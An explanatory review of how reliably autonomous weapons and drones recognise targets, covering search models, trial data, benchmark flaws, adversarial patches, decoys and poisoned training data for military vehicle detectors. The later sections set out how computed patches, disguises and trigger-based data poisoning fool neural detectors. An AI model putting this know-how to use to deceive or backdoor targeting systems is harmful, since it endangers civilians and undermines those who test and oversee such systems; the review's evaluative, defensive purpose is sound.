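Suppose the weapon may attack only after it has declared a target on both of two looks, and the errors in the two looks are independent. The probabilities then multiply, so the chance of recognizing the real target falls from 84 to 71 percent, and the false-alarm rate for ordinary clutter falls from 2.3 percent to about 0.05 percent.

How much a second look helps depends on what the false targets are. If $n = 2.5$ comes entirely from clutter, the second look raises the chance of attacking the target from 0.31 to 0.69 and cuts the chance of a false attack from 0.68 to 0.04. If most of it comes from the three decoys, the chance of attacking the target rises only to 0.38 and the chance of a false attack is still 0.55, because each decoy has a 48 percent chance of passing both looks. Almost all of those false attacks hit decoys, though, and the chance of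 hitting clutter falls from 0.14 to less than 0.01. An independent second look may therefore protect buses very well even if it does little to stop good decoys from drawing munitions.

Requiring confirmation also loses real targets, and where false targets are rare, the loss outweighs the gain. Jacques simulated two munitions flying the same path, with the second required to confirm any declaration by the first. At 0.05 false attacks per square kilometre, confirmation raised the chance of destroying the target from 0.204 to 0.485. At a tenth of that rate, it lowered the chance from 0.723 to 0.703. A commander who counted only targets destroyed would abandon confirmation in the second case, though it would still prevent false attacks.

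If a drone spends longer looking, it is more likely to be lost, and the target may drive away. Kress and colleagues consider drones that survive for an average of ten minutes or more. In an extra minute of looking, about 1 percent of drones that last 100 minutes on average would be lost, compared with nearly 10 percent of those that last ten. Gillen (2001), in *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search*, notes that the area in which a fleeing missile launcher might be grows with the square of the elapsed time. Doubling the delay therefore quadruples the area, and probably the number of false targets too. If $n$ rises from 0.5 to 2 as a result, the chance of attacking the launcher falls from 0.66 to 0.36.

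Looking at an object more times raises the risk of a mistaken attack if a single declaration is enough to trigger one. A drone that circles over the same harmless lorry ten times, with an independent 2.3 percent chance of error each time, has a 21 percent chance of declaring it a target at least once. Requiring the looks to agree before an attack reduces this risk.

### When two checks make the same mistake

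A false-alarm rate of 2.3 percent can arise in two ways. The software may have a 2.3 percent chance of mistaking each of 1,000 harmless objects for a tank on any given look. A second look then reduces the expected false alarms from 23 to about one every two searches. Or 23 of the objects may look so much like tanks that the software mistakes them for tanks every time, while it never mistakes the other 977. A second look by the same software then removes none of the false alarms. A test with one look per object cannot distinguish these cases.

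Jacques gives a milder example. The software mistakes three kinds of non-target for targets 5, 10 and 20 percent of the time, averaging 10 percent over the mix. Once one munition has wrongly declared an object a target, the object is more likely to be of the most deceptive kind, so the chance that a second munition makes the same mistake is 14.5 percent. Two checks therefore let through 1.45 percent of the objects, instead of the 1 percent that multiplying 10 percent by itself gives.

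The same reasoning applies when the second check is a person. Suppose the software mistakes 2 percent of harmless objects for targets, and an operator, tested separately, wrongly approves 5 percent. If their errors were independent, one harmless object in 1,000 would get past both. But the operator sees only the objects the software has already misidentified, often in the same blurred image. If the operator approves 60 percent of those, 12 in 1,000 get through, which is 12 times the rate predicted by multiplying the two error rates.

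Decoys are meant to cause shared errors. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, US air defence officers writing for the Modern War Institute, describe a scenario in which Russian analysts watch drone video of a Patriot battery, identify the launcher, generator and radar, and order a strike. Later viewers notice that the generator is the wrong type and the missiles seem to be wooden. The camera and the analysts fail together because the decoy looks right in the only image they have. Looking for other evidence might not have helped, since Ukrainian crews stay near their decoys and move the equipment to imitate a working unit.

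Sharing information can also spread errors. Gillen, in work that also became a book chapter (Gillen and Jacques, 2002), simulated eight munitions that shared the locations of targets they had found. When one munition misclassified clutter as a target, it could draw others to the same object, and each could repeat the error. Cooperation improved results by roughly 5 to 7 percent when false targets were rare, but could not compensate for a high false-attack rate.

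Different checkers can make different errors on the same picture. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) tests language models directing a perimeter defence. In its examples, a low-cost model misidentified two drones built to look like birds as real birds, while a stronger model given the same images identified artificial features and identical closing speeds. These few examples don't establish an error rate, and a checker that readily flags possible disguises may also flag real birds.

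### When a decoy pays for itself

Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, proposes that a deception is profitable if either the enemy spends more on engaging the decoy than the deceiver spent on it, or the deception gives the deceiver freedom of action. Maurin fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that develops decoys, and so has an interest in the answer, but the tests are sensible.

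The search model can be used to apply the first one. Suppose an attacker sends drones one at a time until one attacks the real target. With $n = 0.5$, this takes 1.5 drones on average without decoys and 3.2 with the three decoys, so the decoys make the attacker use 1.7 more drones. The decoys draw about 1.8 attacks in the process. If each of these attacks destroys a decoy and the defender replaces it, the defender loses roughly one decoy for each extra drone the attacker uses. Apart from the cost of the initial set, the decoys pay for themselves if a decoy is cheaper than a drone.

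Price comparisons are more misleading when the decoy is a drone and the costly weapon is an interceptor. If an interceptor costs 10 units and the object it protects is worth 100, a defender should fire at anything with more than a one in ten chance of being armed and getting through. The defender may therefore be right to fire even if the target turns out to be a decoy that cost the attacker only 1 unit. If interceptors are scarce, however, firing the last one leaves the object exposed to the next armed missile, which can do damage worth far more than the interceptor's price.

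Maurin's second test can matter even when a decoy fails the first. A decoy that the enemy eventually recognises may have given the real unit time to move. Maurin also suggests that a rejected decoy uses up analysts' attention or a classifier's capacity, but calls this a hypothesis. Neither test includes the people who tend the decoy or live beside it.

### What the models leave out

All of these calculations require an estimate of the number of false targets. Kish and colleagues assume that planners can get it from intelligence about the enemy's forces, but decoys corrupt that intelligence. They also assume that false targets are scattered at random, though an enemy has no reason to place decoys that way. If the weapon in the earlier example met all three decoys before anything else, its chance of attacking the target would be about 0.02, compared with the 0.31 that the formula gives.

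The enemy in these models does not learn either. Newer work keeps this simplification. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025), the attacking drones follow precomputed behaviour and never react to the defence. Most of the models also leave out people, though Berman (2006), in a thesis that Kress supervised, modelled a human operator with limited time and munitions.

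Civilians are easier to model than adaptation. Jacques points out that a model can treat civilian vehicles as a separate kind of non-target and estimate how many the weapon will hit. The weapon's rating then depends on how the model scores those hits. One of Gillen's measures awards two points for hitting a high-priority target and one for a low-priority target, and subtracts one for hitting a non-target. Non-targets in the simulation may be military or civilian, so a weapon that hits one low-priority target and one civilian vehicle scores zero.

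The input values are mostly assumptions. Kress and colleagues call theirs only a reasonable reference point, because most such drones were still in development and any real data were probably classified. Jacques found that formulas and simulations agreed to within about 6 percent, but both used the same assumptions, so the agreement shows little more than that the algebra is correct. The false-attack rate also depends on the place as much as on the weapon. Jacques expects it to be far lower when the weapon is searching for a missile launcher in a desert than for a command van near a motorway junction, and suggests estimating it by test-flying the sensor and its software over real terrain.

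## What military trials of target recognition measured

Lincoln Laboratory had already run trials similar to the test flights Jacques proposed. In the early 1990s, its engineers tested an automatic target recognition (ATR) system on radar images of real vehicles and countryside and published the errors made at each stage. Much of that software is now obsolete. But in most such trials nobody tried to deceive the system, so the results still show how often it errs without enemy interference.

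### False alarms per square kilometre

Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993), in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, used images of 5 square kilometres of ground and of 339 targets, 162 of them under radar camouflage. They counted false alarms per square kilometre. The false-alarm rate in the tank example divides errors by the number of non-targets, which nobody can count on a hillside. A count per area avoids this problem, and planners can multiply it by the search area to get $n$, the expected number of false declarations.

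Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, ran a larger test for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their images came from Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, where a radar aircraft had recorded military vehicles and about 30 square kilometres of clutter in autumn 1995. Both systems used the three stages described earlier:

| Stage | Camouflaged targets still detected, 1993 | False alarms per km², 1993 | Targets still detected, 1997 | False alarms per km², 1997 |
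|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-screening | 82% | 30 | 95% | 30 |
| Discrimination | 75% | 3 | 90% | 1 |
| Classification | 70% | 0.3 | 80% | 0.1 |

Each stage removes most of the remaining false alarms but loses a few more targets. The 1993 system detected every uncamouflaged target, but the engineers had trained it on those images and set its thresholds to get a perfect score. The drop from 100 percent to 70 percent on camouflaged targets therefore exaggerates the effect of the camouflage.

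The lowest false-alarm rates are based on very few false alarms. In 1997, the full system made three in 30 square kilometres. If false alarms occur independently, that count is consistent with a true rate between about 0.02 and 0.3 per square kilometre. The 1993 figure corresponds to one or two false alarms in total.

Even a rate of 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre produces many false alarms over a large area. Novak and colleagues expected the Global Hawk, a reconnaissance drone, to photograph 140,000 square kilometres a day by radar. At that rate the software would produce 14,000 false alarms a day, or about one every six seconds. If the area held 1,000 targets, about 5 percent of the software's target declarations would be correct.

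The 1997 system was designed to tolerate false alarms because it passed its candidate targets to people. With it, two image analysts and a supervisor could produce a target report within five minutes, a task that had previously taken seven analysts and a supervisor about half an hour. A searching munition has no analysts to reject false targets. If it swept 25 square kilometres at the same false-alarm rate, $n$ would be 2.5, and by Jacques's formula it would attack the real target only about three times in ten.

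### Vehicles missing from the library

Novak and colleagues gave the 1997 classifier stored images of ten vehicles and tested it on eight others. Six of these were further examples of the stored types. The other two, a Humvee and an M35 truck, were "confusers", which the classifier should have labelled "unknown".

With images that resolved details of 0.3 metres, the classifier was right 93.9 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 84.1 percent at 0.5 metres and 45.4 percent at 1 metre. Its ability to reject the Humvee had already dropped sharply at 0.5 metres. It labelled 187 of 244 Humvee images "unknown" at 0.3 metres, 61 at 0.5 metres and 22 at 1 metre. At 1 metre, it usually mistook the Humvee for an M113 armoured personnel carrier.

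Image sharpening raised the score at 1 metre from 45.4 to 73.4 percent, and the full system used a faster version that scored 70 percent. This version still assigned 110 of 194 Humvee images to one of the ten target types. The Humvee is a common vehicle, but neither it nor civilian pickups were in the system's library. The Humvee mistakes do not count towards the 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre, because that figure covers only the clutter images. A buyer who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that the system almost never picked the wrong object.

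Small changes to a known vehicle caused misses. Even at the finest resolution, the classifier rejected as unknown 39 of 255 images of a test T-72 tank with fuel drums mounted on the back. It rejected only 4 of 251 images of another T-72, which lacked the side skirts of the tank in the library.

### Standard and extended operating conditions

The Redstone images belonged to DARPA's Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme, which aimed to deal with such changes. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) lists the changes the programme's planners had in mind. The radar may view the target from a new angle. The target may have moving parts in a new position, carry different equipment or be a variant of the type. Trees or buildings may hide part of it, or their echoes may overlap its own. Keydel and colleagues warned that a system relying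 on stored examples can handle only the situations in its library. They wanted software that would predict a vehicle's radar image for each new situation.

Most researchers who later used the MSTAR images did rely on examples. In the usual test, called "standard operating conditions", a model learns ten types of military vehicle from images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below horizontal) of 17 degrees, then identifies the same types in images taken at 15 degrees. Neural networks now score about 99 percent. Zhou and colleagues regard the benchmark as close to saturated and doubt that it reflects real conditions, yet more than half of the studies in the field still use it, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) in *ATRNet-STAR*.

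Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, spent almost two years building a harder collection. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings, from bare soil to a city, at depression angles from 15 to 60 degrees. They tested ten models, including ConvNeXt, a general image-recognition network:

| Difference between training and test images | Best of ten models | ConvNeXt |
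|---|---|---|
| None intended | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 88.4% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% | 83.1% |
| Steeper depression angle | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Cluttered scenes instead of simple ones | 33.6% | 16.5% |
| Other sides of the vehicle | 29.0% | 21.1% |

The models had to tell 40 civilian types apart, so a guess would be right 2.5 percent of the time. Confusing two kinds of lorry does no harm if the weapon attacks neither, so an error rate of two in three does not mean that a weapon in a new place would hit the wrong thing that often. Still, the drop is large enough that a score of 96 percent cannot be assumed to apply elsewhere. No single model did best under every change, and Liu and colleagues found no good method for dealing with new scenes and angles.

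The angle results are bad partly because the changes in angle are large. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained ConvNeXt on the same collection with a fixed number of images and varied the angles. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because fewer of them came from the angle that mattered most.

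### How a benchmark can mislead

A model can score well without recognising the vehicle. Shaya blacked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving only a thin frame of ground around the edge, and trained and tested a network on the frames. It identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, when guessing would give 10 percent. This works because the MSTAR team often recorded all the images of one vehicle type against the same background, as *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) notes. The test images share these backgrounds, so a network that relies on them can still score well. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) concludes that this overlap normally hides how closely networks fit the background clutter.

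Researchers had found by 2005 that classifiers could use the background in MSTAR images to identify targets, and newer data has the same problem. On the 40-vehicle collection, Shaya's network reached 63.3 percent accuracy with the vehicles blacked out. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored slightly higher on the same test, which means it relied more on the background.

A network scored 96.8 percent on the scenes it had trained on but only 22.8 percent on new ones. When Shaya trained and tested it on the vehicle alone, without the background, its score in new scenes rose to 30.8 percent, so the background explains only part of the loss. Much of the rest may come from trees and buildings, which hide parts of vehicles or add their own echoes.

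Near-duplicate images can inflate scores too. Two radar images of the same car from almost the same direction are nearly identical, so a model that has memorised one will recognise the other. Shaya warns that splitting such images at random puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. Liu and colleagues split the images for their standard test at random, so their score of 96.4 percent probably overstates how well the models would do on new images, even of the same vehicles in the same places. MSTAR's evaluators took the issue seriously early on, and Ross and Mossing (1999) list a better understanding of independence in evaluation among the programme's achievements.

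The usual tests also contain no unknown objects, since every image shows a vehicle from the list and the model has to choose a name from that list. Shaya tested a milder version of the problem, in which the training images covered all 40 vehicle types but showed ten of them only from an angle other than the test angle. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network correctly identified 9 percent of the test images of those ten types. It would have identified 22.4 percent if its training had included no images of any type at the test angle. It gave 89.5 percent of the images the name of a vehicle that it had been trained on at the test angle. Such a system would work well on most vehicles but give an operator no warning about the rest.

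The viewing angle is usually known, so Shaya suggests that the system compare it with the closest angle in its image library for each type of vehicle and refer the decision to an analyst if the difference is large. This would catch gaps in the coverage of known vehicles, but not a vehicle that is missing from the library altogether.

Modern scores are also hard to convert into false alarms per square kilometre. Zhou and colleagues describe how researchers moved from detection and false-alarm probabilities to mean average precision, which averages precision over many thresholds and then over classes. The test sets contain many targets, which raises precision. SARDet-100K, one of the largest, has about two labelled objects per image. A model that scores very well on it could still produce thousands of false alarms over empty countryside.

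### The Air Force test of 2021

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes December 2021 remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, about an experimental target recognition program that failed outside its training conditions. Engineers first gave the program data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor looking almost straight down for several missiles. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" although its confidence was 90 percent, and he blamed the training data.

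The story is plausible, since the accuracy of Shaya's networks fell to a similar level when the angle changed by 45 degrees, though on a different task. But the public account consists of one officer's rounded figures. Simpson did not name the program, say how many images it processed or separate misses from false alarms. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from the account how much each contributed. It is also unclear whether "90 percent" was an average of the program's scores or the accuracy its developers had expected.

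Later accounts have made the test sound more like combat. Military Times wrote that the program had scored roughly 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test with data from a second sensor. The test is good evidence that a military program can be badly wrong and very confident after a change of viewpoint, but it can't be used to estimate how often fielded weapons err.

### What is known about fielded systems

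The most concrete public figures for drones in Ukraine are the distances at which they recognise targets. CSIS reports that these have grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Some of its interviewees make the drones, so they have an interest in reporting long ranges.

A lock-on range means little without error rates, because a developer can extend it by lowering the recognition threshold. At 2 kilometres a vehicle covers about a quarter as many pixels as at 1 kilometre. In the 1997 radar test, coarser images made the classifier much worse at rejecting unknown vehicles. Cameras may behave differently, but a force should know the false-alarm rate at 2 kilometres before it lets drones lock on from that distance.

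Militaries and manufacturers publish very few results from trials of target recognition, and most of the public work from 2026 is laboratory benchmarks. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), a paper for a military conference in Bath, tests public models on new images of partly hidden and distant military vehicles. It uses civilian training data because so little military data is public. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) counts misses and false detections separately and tests each model on five datasets, four of which were not used to train it. This is a much better design than a single test on familiar data, but benchmark results may still differ from a working system's performance. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026), on software that detects drones by their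 radio signals, notes a discrepancy between results on recorded data and live behaviour.

Rare errors also take many tests to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system mistakes fewer than one bus in 1,000 for a target, testers would need to try it on about 3,000 different buses without a single mistake. Repeated photographs of the same bus would not count as separate tests.

More testing of this kind would still not show how the software performs against an enemy who adapts to it. A trial over ordinary countryside measures how well the software separates targets from clutter, but not from decoys that an opponent has yet to build. Even when Lincoln Laboratory camouflaged targets in 1993, nobody adjusted the camouflage after seeing which vehicles the system had found. An army at war could do so, and could also choose the weather and the background.

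## What experiments with deliberate deception found

Researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network mislabel it. Later experiments applied the idea to aircraft, cars, ships and boats. A detector can miss nearly every target when researchers paste an adversarial pattern into a digital image, but the pattern usually has much less effect when they print it and film it on a real vehicle from the air. In most of the experiments, researchers counted only missed targets, so the results provide little evidence on how often deception makes a weapon attack the wrong object.

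### Altered digital images

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, mainly at the Dutch research institute TNO, tried to hide parked aircraft from YOLOv2, a widely used object detector. Parked aircraft are hard to cover with nets. The researchers used a complete copy of the detector (white-box access) to compute patterns, then pasted these onto aircraft in 850 aerial and satellite images that they had not used in the computation.

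Any patch covers part of an aircraft and makes it harder to recognise, so they also tested patches of random noise. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, made the same comparison for cars seen from above, with white-box access to the later YOLOv3. The table gives the detectors' average precision in both experiments:

| Position of the patch | No patch | Arbitrary pattern | Computed pattern |
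|---|---|---|---|
| On the aircraft, 4% of the box around it | 100% | 52% | 6% |
| On the aircraft, 1% of the box | 100% | 94% | 38% |
| Beside the aircraft, same size as the larger patch | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| On the car's roof | 56% | 20% | 6% |
| Around the car | 56% | 27% | 7% |

The aircraft start at 100 percent because Adhikari and colleagues counted whatever the detector found without patches as correct.

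The computed patterns clearly have an effect of their own, especially the small one on the aircraft. But on the car roofs, an arbitrary pattern accounts for 36 of the 50 points of average precision lost. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed patterns. That fits the detector's confidence scores, which fell by 73 percent with the computed roof pattern and 29 percent with an arbitrary one, but not the average precision. An experiment that doesn't test an arbitrary pattern can greatly overstate the benefit of computing one.

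Average precision reflects both misses and false alarms. For the larger aircraft patch, the drop in average precision certainly came from misses. With precision held at 80 percent, the detector found none of the patched aircraft.

A pattern can also increase both missed detections and false alarms. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, digitally weakened parts of ships' echoes in 100 synthetic aperture radar images. With white-box access to a YOLOv5 detector, they raised its miss rate from 4 to 41 percent and its false alarms from 0.04 to 1.02 per image. They also describe a third failure, the confidence drop, in which the detector still finds the ship but gives it a much lower score.

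Lowering the threshold would recover some of the ships with reduced scores but would also produce more false alarms. The false alarms in the tests are harder to interpret because Zhang, Qin and Wang do not break them down by type. Some may be badly placed boxes around the real ship, which the usual scoring counts as both a miss and a false alarm. A missile aimed at such a box might still hit the ship. Others may lie on empty water or on a pier with people on it. The researchers also tested only stored images. Producing the effect at sea would require a jammer that altered the radar's echoes in just the right way, and they did not build one.

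Making a target disappear seems easier than making it look like something harmless. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) pasted patches onto images of explosive drone boats to test the kind of camera used to guard harbours. The patches hid the boat in up to 29 percent of attempts, and less often when the patch designer knew less about the detection model. None of the 420 configurations made the detector relabel a hostile boat as a harmless one. Adhikari and colleagues do cite an earlier experiment in which patches made an image classifier label a military vessel as civilian, but a detector can also report nothing, which most classifiers cannot do.

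### Simulated scenes and scale models

A simulator lets researchers vary height, angle and light one at a time. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, placed a decal on top of simulated vehicles and viewed it from heights of 19 to 63 metres. They had white-box access to two models, one that draws boxes around objects and one that labels every pixel, and also tested the decal on several others.

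It hardly affected the box-drawing detectors. After they subtracted the effect of an ordinary decal of the same size, the computed one caused at most 2.6 percentage points more misses. Pixel-labelling models varied far more, and for the one that the designers had full access to, success depended heavily on height:

| Height of the camera, looking almost straight down | Vehicles hidden |
|---|---|
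| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

From higher up, each pixel covers more of the decal, so its fine detail blurs. Across all heights, the success rate also fell as the camera tilted, from 29 percent when it was within ten degrees of vertical to zero when it was more than 60 degrees off. An approaching drone often sees a vehicle from the side, where a roof decal is barely visible.

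Published pictures of such attacks can be misleading, because a pattern is much more effective if it only has to work on one image. When Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, every pattern succeeded, but an army cannot repaint a vehicle for each frame of the enemy's video. A single printable decal, meant to work on any vehicle, succeeded on 42 percent of the same images.

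Requiring a decal to be printable and look like a plausible design also reduced the success rate, from 4.2 to 0.1 percent in a matched comparison with a smaller decal.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal, fixed it to two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances matching the simulated heights. The decal failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. It succeeded once, in a closer photograph that they had excluded because of its distance. The success rate in the simulation was 12 percent, and 21 failures are consistent with a true rate of up to 13 percent, so the test cannot show that printing destroyed the effect. They make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

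Patterns that cover a whole vehicle have done better in tests on scale models. *CNCA* (2024) used two toy Audis at one-twelfth scale and reports that detectors recognised the plain one but not the camouflaged one. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used a projector and 3D-printed scenes and reports that its camouflage succeeded every time. But it had few samples, and its success rate depends on the detector's threshold. In one set of images, the threshold for declaring a vehicle was 0.806 and some camouflaged vehicles scored up to about 0.7, so a force using a lower threshold might have found them.

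In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, simulated small metal reflectors in radar images of military vehicles. A reflector at the centre of each vehicle cut the detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 percent, while reflectors scattered at random had no measurable effect. The figure does not separate misses from false alarms. The researchers regard the method as a poor way to hide anything, since a bright spot in a radar image attracts attention and may lead the enemy to send a camera.

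### Full-size vehicles

Woo and Lee also report outdoor results for three real cars with printed patches, filmed from a ten-storey building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. They credit the results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements are probably several years old. The patches reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level. If a car normally scored 0.90, it would average between 0.18 and 0.67 with a patch. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would usually miss a car averaging 0.18 and usually find one averaging 0.67.

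Patches around the car had reduced confidence most in digital tests, but outdoors, patches on the roof generally worked better. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes in viewpoint disrupt the patches on the ground, while a roof patch moves with the car. So digital tests may not even show which of two deceptions is stronger. The outdoor results include no arbitrary pattern for comparison and no count of false alarms.

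At RAND, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep through desert and dense vegetation while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (120 metres). They had full access to the inner workings of three detectors and made patches meant to fool them. The patches cut detection to almost zero in digital tests, but on the real Jeep they stopped working once the drone was above roughly 100 feet (30 metres).

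Even below that height, the effect would not always save the Jeep. In one example, the detectors drew boxes around two separate parts of it instead of one around the whole. An experimenter would count that as an error, but a weapon aimed at either box would still hit the Jeep.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that video would defeat even a pattern that worked in 99 percent of frames, because at 30 frames a second the software would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This overestimates the searcher's chances, because frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next. Acting on any single positive frame would also multiply false alarms, since each frame is another chance for a mistake.

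They concluded more broadly that most computed patterns for hiding objects are impractical in war. They were considering surveillance aircraft, some as far as 250 kilometres away, and estimated that a pattern would have to be the size of a football field. The newer results mostly support their conclusion about distance, but the outdoor results for cars suggest that 30 metres is not a general limit. The limit presumably depends on the pattern's size and the camera's resolution.

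A pattern that works only at close range would matter more against a drone that searches slowly at low height than against a fast one. Small drones come much closer than surveillance aircraft, but one flying at 100 km/h covers the last 30 metres in about a second, and by then it has usually been locked on to its target for some time.

Ordinary camouflage needs no access to the enemy's model. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested such camouflage against GroundingDINO, a newer detector that can search for objects described in words. They trained the detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. Its performance dropped substantially on 303 photographs of real vehicles under foliage, nets or multi-spectral covers, which are designed to work against several kinds of sensor.

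The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, so the vehicles were still easy to see, and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The types included the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, and a force that confused the two might fire on its own side. The main measure, mean average precision, does not show how often the detector mistook one for the other.

### Why effects shrink outside the laboratory

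Weather seems to weaken patterns less than distance does, at least in simulation. When Woo and Lee added artificial rain, fog, snow and changes of light to their images, the roof patch still reduced the detector's confidence by 64 percent, compared with 73 percent in the original images. The same weather harmed the detector more than the patch, cutting average precision on cars without patches from 56 to 34 percent. Real rain can also soak or dirty a printed patch, which the simulation did not include.

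Whether the attacker knows the model may matter more, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues at RAND found that secrecy gave a classifier little protection on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny digital photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier was normally right 73 percent of the time. Attacks made with full knowledge of it cut its accuracy to 8 percent, and attacks made without knowing its design or training data cut it to 18 percent.

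Results for larger models applied to vehicles are less uniform. Shrestha and colleagues tested their decal on pixel-labelling models that they had not used to compute it, and it hid between 2 and 78 percent of vehicles, depending on the model. These figures do not subtract the effect of an ordinary decal. An army that painted such a pattern on its vehicles could not know in advance how well it would work, and could not easily find out except by waiting to see which vehicles the enemy attacked.

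An enemy who can steal the model no longer has this problem, but may also have better ways to attack. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, with such access, attacking the software or hardware around a model is often more practical than computing a pattern. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many attacks of this kind.

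### Dummies and disguises

None of these experiments tested a physical dummy and a computed pattern on the same detector, so any comparison of the two has to rely partly on reasoning. Zhang and colleagues discuss decoys but leave testing them to future work.

A dummy is probably better than a computed pattern at causing false alarms. A full-size inflatable tank imitates the shape that every tank detector has to learn, so it still looks like a tank from 60 metres up, from the side and to a model that the dummy's makers have never seen. A computed pattern exploits weaknesses of particular models, and in most of these tests it only removed detections. A printed pattern would probably also have little effect on an infrared camera, since its colours need not differ in temperature. A dummy can be heated, though that costs more.

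A physical disguise also seems better for making a hostile object look harmless. The Houthis in Yemen have used fishing boats as camouflage in attacks on merchant ships, and some of the attacking boats have carried dummies that could pass for a crew. Reifschneider assumes, without testing, that such a disguise would get a boat labelled harmless. The assumption is reasonable, since a converted fishing boat still looks like a fishing boat on camera. Real fishermen are at risk if the defender responds by treating fishing boats as suspect.

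The two kinds of deception also differ in whether people can correct them. A colourful patch is obvious to a person who looks at the image, and when Adhikari and colleagues made theirs less colourful, it worked much less well. A good dummy may fool the person too. But if the software discards images in which it finds nothing, nobody will see even an obvious patch, so human review can catch the software's false alarms but not the targets it misses.

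### Poisoned training data

Experimenters have also tested data poisoning. In the patch-based version, an attacker secretly adds a small picture to some of the training images and changes those images' labels. The model is supposed to learn to associate the picture with the wrong class, so that displaying it later causes a misclassification.

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested this at TNO on 1,456 photographs of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars, mostly taken from the ground. They tried to make YOLOv3 and YOLOv10 label objects as military trucks whenever the picture appeared. The table gives the range of YOLOv10's results across picture sizes. The F1 score combines precision and hit rate.

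| Training images poisoned | F1 score on clean images | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | – |
| 20% | 88–92% | 5–10% |
| 30% | 80–86% | 17–39% |
| 40% | 65–77% | 37–50% |

An attack that corrupts two-fifths of the training images and cuts the score by at least 18 points would probably be noticed. The poisoned models also often mislabelled clean images as military trucks, sometimes as often as they mislabelled images containing the picture. Liezenga and colleagues therefore suspect that the false labels caused most of the errors and that the picture had little effect.

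That makes the attack a poor way to control a weapon, but it could still be dangerous. A model trained on thousands of wrong labels may misidentify a civilian car as a military truck even when no enemy is nearby and the image contains no trigger. Liezenga and colleagues do not report how many errors were of this kind. Attacks on simpler image classifiers require far less corrupted data, and the researchers warn that the risk would grow if someone adapted these attacks for detectors.

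They also built a program that searches training images for suspicious patches. On their military photographs, the area under its ROC curve was 0.94. On an ordinary collection, it was right 95 percent of the time, but half of those test images were poisoned. If only 100 of 10,000 images were poisoned, and the program had the same error rate on poisoned and clean images, it would catch 95 of the poisoned ones and also flag 495 clean ones. That would still leave only 590 images to check by hand instead of 10,000. The program missed almost all patches that were much smaller than the size it was set to look for.

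### Defences and their costs

Keeping a model secret or altering its input can make it perform worse. At RAND, Zhang and colleagues considered dividing the training data among several models and holding some in reserve in case the enemy stole one. Each model then trained on less data and performed worse. Under an attack by someone who knew nothing about the model, one trained on a third of the data was right 10 to 12 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for one trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels before classification made attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy by 20 percent when there was no attack.

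They also suggest examining each image at several scales, since a pattern designed for one scale usually fails at another. This should reduce misses, but if a detection at any one scale is enough to declare a target, checking more scales also produces more false alarms.

Adversarial training adds deceptive images to the training data with their correct labels. It tends to work best against the kinds of deception in that data, and it often makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. Woo and Lee recommend including patches in places where someone could actually put them.

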